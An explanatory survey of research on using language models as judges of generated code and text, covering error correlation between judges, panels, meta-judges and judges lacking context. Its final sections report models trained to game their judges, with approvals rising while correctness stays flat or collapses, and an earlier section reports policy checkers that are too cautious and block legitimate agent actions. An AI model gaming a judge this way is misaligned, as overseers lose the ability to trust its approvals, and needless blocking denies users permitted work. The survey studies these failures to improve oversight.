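In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the policy into a formal specification and then writes a program, called a checker, that tests an agent's actions against the specification. Lean or Z3 proves that the checker gives the answer the specification requires for every input, so a person has to compare only the specification with the policy and doesn't need to read the checker's code.

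A human check of all 20 rules in a telecom company's policy found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but even if one in ten translations were wrong on average, a set of 20 would contain no mistakes about 12% of the time. The result also depends on how carefully the checker read the rules, and programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment often approved incorrect assertions.

On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, an agent scored 32.2% without checkers, 83.8% with the proven checkers and 87.7% with manually validated Python checkers. Both sets of checkers included extra rules from other sources. Checkers based on the policy alone raised the score only to 42.1%. Because the policy was incomplete, adding rules that the team found by studying recorded runs raised the score to 71.1%. For instance, the policy allowed customers to add at most 2 GB of data, while the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A faithful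 translation would permit 1 GB, and comparing it with the policy's text could not reveal the error.

Vague policies can also make checkers too cautious. AgentSafetyBench, another set of tests for AI agents, lists failures to avoid, such as "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information", but doesn't specify what information is necessary. Checkers based on this list raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but lowered its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely from 98.2% to 95.4%. With extra checks based on each user's request, helpfulness fell to 89.3%. Bhat and colleagues explain that the checkers sometimes block legitimate actions because they are cautious when the policy is vague. A proof can't correct this, because the checker is doing what its specification requires.

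## Does using a different model make the check independent?

A model that judges its own translation of a requirement may misread the same clause twice. Using a judge from another company may not fix this. In the access-policy checks by Habib and colleagues, adding a judge from a second model family caught only one more error. A second model helps less the more often both models are wrong about the same items.

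### The rate of shared error

Suppose two judges read the same faulty artifacts. Judge 1 wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and judge 2 a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when judge 1 accepts a faulty artifact and 0 when it doesn't, and define E₂ the same way for judge 2. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the rate of shared false acceptance. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂. The covariance is their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives

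rate at which both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the error correlation. It is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and positive if they tend to accept the same faulty artifacts. If each judge accepts 10% of faulty artifacts, the standard deviations are both 0.3 and the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%:

| Error correlation | Both accept | Share of one judge's false acceptances that the other catches |
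|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The value 0.26 is the average that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured for pairs of models from different families in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, and 0.36 is their average for pairs from the same family. At 0.26, the second judge is still useful because it catches two thirds of the first one's false acceptances. But more than 3% of faulty artifacts would get past both judges, compared with the 1% a team would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

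A more independent judge can be a worse choice if it is less accurate. Suppose the second judge has a 10% error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first judge's. Replacing it with a judge that has a 15% error rate and a correlation of 0.26 leaves the rate at which both judges wrongly accept the same output at about 4.3%, no better than before.

Requiring both judges to approve also increases false rejections. If each judge rejects 20% of correct artifacts, together they reject 36% when their errors are independent and 30% when the correlation is 0.36. Correlation therefore reduces the false rejections a second judge adds, but also the number of additional faulty artifacts it catches.

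### When one of the models wrote the artifact

The formula assumes that both models judge the same items. When one model generates and the other judges, the faulty items come from the generator's mistakes, so the relevant error rate is how often the judge is wrong about those items.

Suppose the generator and the judge each misread 10% of requirements, and the judge accepts a faulty program exactly when it misreads the requirement too. If the misreadings are independent, the judge accepts 10% of the generator's faulty programs. If their correlation is 0.26, both models misread 3.3% of requirements, which is a third of those the generator misreads, so the judge accepts 33% of the faulty programs. At 0.36 it accepts 42%. A judge's error rate on planted bugs or on another model's mistakes can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on this generator's work. Real judges should do somewhat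 better than this simplified calculation suggests, because two models can misread a requirement in different ways, and a judge may recognise a mistake it would have made itself.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters which model wrote the answers being checked. In the study, 21 open models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. The tasks included Sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge, but not code. The researchers calculated the verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts minus the share among all answers. If 70% of a model's answers are correct and 85% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

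The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a model from the same family had written it, and slightly less likely if an unrelated model had. Judges' preference for their own writing may contribute to this. Another likely reason is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are hard ones, which it can't easily catch by checking again. Some models also already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

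Using a checker from a different model family did not by itself make the check independent. Among checkers from other families, those whose own solutions were most similar to the generating model's were more likely to accept its wrong answers and produced smaller gains.

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

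Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. These percentages are also not values of ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happens. They do show why agreement between models can mislead. Two models that misread a requirement in the same way seem to confirm each other, whereas different misreadings may lead to a disagreement that alerts someone.

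Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of theirs, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

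They also used one strong model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of models better than the one supplying the key. A code judge that is weaker than the generator could similarly reject correct work that it can't assess properly.

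Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges that read the answers also favour models similar to themselves. Their similarity measure, CAPA, corrects agreement for chance with the same formula as Cohen's κ. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the original pair would reach if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

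Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for each model's real accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

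A very different type of model may not help much either. Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities without writing any text, shared most of its confident errors with ordinary language models. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same for a second model of this type, Perplexity's Decider. On Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts were the same wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

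### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues examined whether lower correlation between families leads to fewer shared errors. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. For this comparison they used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares the activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe is fitted to separate the two groups as well as possible.

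| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both kinds of probe, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell by less than one percentage point with the mass-mean probes and rose slightly with the logistic probes. The correlation term in the formula accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a modest drop in correlation could remove only a small part of the total. Two of the families also had just one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which raised the rates for cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the rate with the logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family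 pairs, while the mass-mean probes still showed the same drop of about one point.

Individual pairs differed far more, with rates of shared false acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A team would therefore learn much more by testing a few candidate pairs on its own examples than by checking which companies made the models.

Improving accuracy helped more than changing model families. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' printed yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that the same proportion were yes as with the mass-mean probes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. With the probes, the rate was 9.1%. The probes' errors were no less correlated than those of the printed answers, so nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes.

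The claims in this study were fixed statements and questions, not programs, and neither model had written them. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

Calculating ρ requires items whose right answers are known. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which they call the consistency floor. Each judge assesses a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. Exactly one of the two is true, so a judge that accepts both is wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both judges accept a false claim.

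For the refund policy described earlier, the two claims could be "this rule limits the total refunded on an order" and "this rule does not limit the total refunded on an order". Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and the actual rate of shared false acceptance is 10%.

In the other 4 pairs, both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. If both judges misread the faulty refund rule as limiting the order's total, they will accept the first claim and reject the second, as they would if the rule were correct. Their answers contain no contradiction, so this check can't find the error. More unlabelled examples wouldn't help, because judges that are right and judges that are wrong in the same way could give the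 same answers.

The floor can therefore miss most of the shared errors. For printed answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it captured 30% to 78% of them, depending on the dataset; for the probes, it captured 5% to 77%. Consistent judges rarely contradict themselves, so a floor near zero may mean that they share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent. A misread requirement will probably cause consistent errors, since a judge that misreads it is likely to apply the same reading to both claims.

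The method also needs the claims in each pair to be opposites, with exactly one true. A model that generates the pairs might produce two false claims, and accepting both would then count as one shared error instead of two. If both claims were true, accepting them would count as an error even though the judges had made none.

No similar method can give a useful upper bound, because without labels every claim that both judges accept could in principle be false. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their printed answers were false, while the lower bound was only 2% to 11%.

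### How many independent votes a panel contains

If two judges share many errors, a larger panel may seem like the answer. Suppose n judges have the same error rate and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance for a single judge. With independent judges, it would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

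independent judges. This is the effective number of judges. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so beyond a certain point, adding judges makes almost no difference.

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.26 | At ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

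All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, though that is much lower than their overall error rate. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

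Some of this correlation may come from the choice of task. People disagreed about many of the items, and if all nine models preferred a defensible minority reading, Kohli would count nine errors. A team also can't identify the best judge until somebody has labelled the data, so it might still choose a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge.

Voting worked better in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon. A panel of 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, decided whether the text about a product supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver for a laptop stand. The average error correlation was 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote still agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

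The way the researchers made those labels favours the panel. If the majority vote matched the data generator's original label, they accepted that label without review, so any judge that disagreed was automatically marked wrong. Experts decided only the 11% of cases where the two differed. The panel's advantage over its best member may therefore be smaller than it looks. However, an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels found only 12 errors, which suggests that most of the labels were sound.

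The two studies are compatible, because the effective number of judges doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best member. The formula treats all judges as equally accurate. If one judge is much better than the rest, as on one of Kohli's datasets, the weaker judges can outvote it when it is right. A panel of similarly accurate judges can improve on a single judge even if its votes carry only as much information as two or three independent ones.

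Using different models also improved accuracy more than using different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' tests, three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. The full panel still made 630 errors. In 235 of them, the majority accepted an attribute that the text didn't support, which is the kind of error that matters most for approvals.

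### Two reviewers looking for the same faults

A reviewer that lists faults can be useful even if it misses many, as long as it finds some that the other reviewer missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 files written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. The files were ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

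In the main comparison, Claude reviewed the files in a new session and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). Using GPT-5.4 for the second review therefore caught more errors than using Claude again.

The two models still tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together. They both missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 by the formula for shared error. This is within the range that Gorbett and colleagues found on a very different task.

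GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 files with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that also differed from the generator, scored no higher than Claude reviewing in a new session. Song could not separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from the effect of using a different model, because one model generated all the files and the outside reviewers differed in both respects.

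The pattern also varied by file type. Claude had the best overall score on code, while every outside reviewer beat it on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that the result for all 30 files applies to code.

The data have more serious problems. No raw output exists for Claude's reviews, only summaries that a Claude session wrote into files. In one batch, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that batch, which was not part of the main comparison, but nobody can verify the other Claude records either. Song also never hand-checked the program that matched findings to planted errors, and it could credit a reviewer just for naming the right line.

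The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4 because of language. The matching program looked for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Mixed pairs did find more of the errors in repeated runs (45% to 57%, compared with 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews), but all of those runs have the same weaknesses. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a capable second reviewer finds additional faults, though its evidence about how many is weak.

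### The precedent in human-written software

Engineers asked the same question about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, several are very unlikely to fail together.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the least reliable was correct on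 more than 99% of the tests.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two program versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The statistic Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. The shared faults found by the time of their report all involved students from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented those faults.

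Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't think the specification had caused these mistakes.

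Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what it had done. Their original conclusion was only that the method could be much less reliable than calculations based on independence would predict, not that the method was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of a million further inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs where different agents had written the programs and both sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same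 inputs. A common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Despite the shared faults, voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

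Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

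Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary tests. Part of the difference arises because the overlap score can go higher when there are more tests, and the problems had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

Unlike Kim et al. and Goel et al., Nogueira et al. found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But the studies measured different things. The earlier two looked at whether models chose the same wrong answer, whereas two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Nogueira et al. also excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests. It is therefore still unclear whether better models make more similar mistakes in code.

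Models can also share an error because they work from the same ambiguous text. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification left open how to measure certain angles, and versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a method whose results differed from the reference program's in very close cases. A judge from another company would have worked from the same specification. Likewise, the generator and the judge may both choose the more common reading of "remove duplicates", and a more independent judge would still lack the information needed to tell which reading was intended.

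## What happens when the judge also needs checking, or when a system acts on its reports?

The reason for having a judge check a generated artifact is also a reason to check the judge:

1. A model's translation of a requirement needs checking because models sometimes misread requirements.
2. The judge is also a model, and it reads the same requirement.
3. So the judge's verdict needs checking too.
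4. If another model checks that verdict, steps 2 and 3 apply to it as well.

By this argument, every verdict needs a further check, however many models helped produce it. The practical danger is recursive failure, in which a checker repeats the kind of mistake it was meant to catch and any added checkers do the same. If the generator misreads "at most $500 in refunds per order" as a limit on each refund, the judge may make the same mistake, and so may a third model reviewing the judge's verdict.

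### Where the regress can stop

The error rates in earlier sections strongly support step 1. Step 2 is weaker, because checking can be easier than producing, so a judge might be wrong much less often than the generator. A hard Sudoku grid, for example, may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. But Sudoku's rules leave nothing to interpret, whereas a judge of the refund code has to work out what "per order" means, just as the generator did. The models that Tan and colleagues compared were also worse at judging solutions to coding problems than at solving them.

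One can also accept step 3 and reply that a check only has to reduce errors, not eliminate them. That is true of the first judge, but each further judge helps less. Suppose a generator produces 900 correct artifacts and 100 faulty ones, and every judge accepts 10% of the faulty ones and rejects 20% of the correct ones. Suppose also that 4 of the faulty artifacts contain a misreading that all the judges share, while their other errors are independent (the numbers are invented):

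| Judges that must all approve | Faulty artifacts left, no shared misreading | Faulty artifacts left, 4 shared | Correct artifacts left | Faulty share of approvals, 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 576 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 461 | 0.87% |

The second judge is useful, but the third removes 115 correct artifacts and almost no faulty ones, so the approved work is slightly worse than before. The overlap in this example is close to the figure in the previous section for two models from the same family.

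Step 4 applies only to models, so the chain can end in evidence that doesn't come from a model, such as the result of running the code or an answer from the person who wanted it. Running the refund rule on two $300 refunds shows that it allows both, but someone still has to know that it should refuse the second.

People can't answer every question, so some systems consult them only when judges disagree. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes this for checking AI systems' responses against rules such as the EU's AI Act. On 49 test cases, four small models agreed with the correct labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and none was best on every criterion. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the wrong verdicts, and it would miss errors that come from a misreading all the judges share.

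### Judges that judge judges

A meta-judge is a model that evaluates another judge's verdict. It is usually given the original question, the answer, and the first judge's score and explanation. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the research, which is still sparse.

One approach uses the meta-judge as a filter. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), several models scored 350 judgements, and the system kept only those above a threshold. Silva and colleagues report that this raised precision, the share of kept judgements that were right, by over 15% on JudgeBench. The gain supports the reply that a check need only reduce errors, but somebody else must still decide the cases the filter discards.

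Another method, Meta-Rewarding, has one model answer questions, judge its own answers and then judge those judgements, and trains the model on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that itself uses a model judge, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, though the gains slowed in later rounds. The meta-judge still had position bias after attempts to remove it, and the judge gave high scores too freely.

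Meta-judges don't reliably remove the first judge's biases. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), they were about as consistent as a single judge and had modestly less position bias. Adding an unbiased judge helped little unless the meta-judge could identify it. Silva and colleagues call meta-judging promising but conclude that stacking layers of models has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth.

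*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a second-level judge in a commercial system that automatically rewrites the prompts of AI agents that review contracts and check legal compliance. A model called the Teacher reviews each proposed change. The system then reruns its test cases and undoes any change that lowers the score. In about 50 rounds, the Teacher approved six changes that made the agents worse, including one that cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

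The six approvals show why Wahi lets fixed checks overrule the Teacher but doesn't let the Teacher overrule them. The Teacher read the text of each change and could only predict its effect, while rerunning the cases measured it. The approvals alone don't give a false acceptance rate, because that also requires the number of harmful changes the Teacher stopped.

### What a later judge cannot recover

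Each step added to a pipeline may also lose some of the information it receives. Suppose a policy with 50 conditions is turned into a summary, then a list of rules, then a formal specification and finally code, and each step loses 2% of the conditions it receives. About four conditions will be missing from the code. A judge that compares the code only with the formal specification can find at most the one lost in the last step, because the other three are missing from both.

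Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give a general condition for when a shortened text is good enough for a judge. If two different requirements would produce the same shortened text, every possible artifact must deserve the same verdict under both. "Refunds are limited to $500" fails this test because it could summarise a limit on each refund or on the total refunded per order, and refund code that is right for the first policy is wrong for the second. A judge that sees only the summary has to give that code the same verdict under either policy, so it will be wrong under one of them.

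Information theory states the limit as the data-processing inequality. If W is the original requirement, Z the text passed to the judge and V the verdict, and V depends on W only through Z, then

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; Z),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A more capable judge can make better use of Z but can't add what Z lacks. It can guess from general knowledge, for example that refund limits usually apply to whole orders. Such guesses are least reliable for unusual rules, and those are the rules a company most needs to write down.

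A meta-judge that reads only the first judge's explanation is even less able to catch that judge's mistakes, because the explanation may omit the condition the first judge overlooked. Every judge in a chain should therefore receive the original requirement, as the final judge in claimcheck does.

### A stronger judge or a better-informed one

Kumar and colleagues, all at the company Hosho, measured how much worse a judge performs when it can't see the material an output had to respect. They gave the same judge the same outputs with and without that material, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

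In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge given only this reply flagged no problems in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a price range per square foot.

The team tested three judges on answers from RAGTruth, a set of AI-written texts in which people had marked the errors. The F1 scores show how closely the text each judge flagged matched those marks:

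| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it did worse without the source than Gemini did with it. On 1,100 claims from another collection, LLM-AggreFact, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Three judges are too few to rule out that another model could do better without the source, but upgrading the judge didn't make up for the missing source here.

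Judges without the source also raised many false alarms. On RAGTruth, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source.

Giving the judge the source didn't always help. It raised balanced accuracy by only about one percentage point on summaries of long documents, and on two sets of translations out of English, the judge found fewer errors when it had the source. A judge may not need the whole source. With only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full text, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

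Giving the judge the wrong material can make it less accurate. When it received the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, the original article raised balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 76.9%, but adding a correct summary written by a person lowered it to 61.8%. The judge apparently treated accurate sentences as errors because the human summary didn't include the same information. Providing the correct answer did help on questions with only one right answer. But many different programs can meet the same requirement, just as many summaries can fit the same article, so a judge that receives one correct program may wrongly reject others.

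### When a system acts on the reports

A poorly informed judge does more damage when a model revises its work to satisfy the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 constraints a program could check, such as a word limit. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which had written the responses, revised them once after receiving a report, and the program counted how many constraints the revisions met. The team repeated the test with Llama on 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems.

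| What the model received | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original version) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a poorly informed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The poorly informed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the response but not the instructions. Its reports lowered the share of constraints met from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without a report raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving them a true list of the unmet constraints raised it to 90%. The bad reports hardly changed how many constraints the models fixed (90, compared with 98 without a report), but they increased the number broken from 56 to 331. In 185 of those cases, the judge had flagged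 a constraint that the response already met. The models broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere.

Few organisations would hide the whole task from a judge, so the team also ran a more realistic test on 300 of the responses. The judge saw the user's request but none of the constraints, as if these were in a separate system prompt. After one revision, the share of constraints met was still 8 percentage points lower than at the start and 13.9 points lower than when the models were only told to revise. A code reviewer that sees a change and a short task description, but not the company's policy, is similarly unaware of some of the constraints.

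More rounds made the results worse. With the judge that saw only the response, the share on those 300 responses fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. A repair loop that runs until such a judge reports no more problems could make the output much worse before it stops.

Even without feedback, merely telling the model to revise led it to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions in the arithmetic column. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a word limit by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation, so it changes correct answers. Jin and Chen's filter, described earlier, guards against this in code.

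When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, its poorly informed reports followed the same pattern, with losses on all three tasks. Its informed reports were much more useful than Gemini's and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 15.7 percentage points. So the choice of judge matters once the judge has the right material.

The measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues drew on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, and wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and most of the quantitative ones failed. They also predicted the wrong ranking of the kinds of feedback in the main revision test. After seeing those results, they proposed that precise reports help and imprecise ones harm, an explanation that does fit the later tests. The predictions were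 in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the team wrote them. The revising models were also small, and a stronger one might ignore more of the bad advice.

### Selecting and training against a judge

Some pipelines have the generator try again until the judge approves. On hard tasks, this can work poorly even with a fairly good judge. Suppose only one attempt in 100 is correct, and the judge approves 80% of correct attempts and 10% of faulty ones. By the formula in the first section, the first approved attempt has about a 93% chance of being faulty.

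Training against a judge's verdicts can raise the 10%, because the generator learns to make the kinds of mistakes the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to produce answers to school mathematics problems that it would judge correct. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

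If c is the share of correct answers, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then the judge approves c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a of all answers. Subtracting c gives the amount by which the approval rate overstates accuracy:

(1 − c) × a − c × r.

The approval rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − c, where c is the share of correct answers. With 20% of answers correct, it can be at most 80 percentage points too high, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. Accuracy was low because the experiment deliberately kept the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap was 8.6 points. Approval rates can therefore be most inflated when generators are weak and tasks are hard.

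Training the model to win approval caused the inflated approvals. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and even a panel of three model families that required a unanimous vote went from accepting 44% to 55%. Zhou found the same pattern in code and competition mathematics when a judge picked the best of several answers, with no training involved.

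Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against several judges on similar problems. These are four of the 12 combinations, before training and after 150 steps:

| Model in training | Judge | Answers the judge approved | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
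| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

In the first row, the judge ended up approving everything while the model got almost everything wrong. More accurate judges were generally fooled less, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. Training on the correct answers improved the larger model by 5.4 points. It did not clearly improve the smaller one, so the judge may not be the only reason the smaller model failed to improve.

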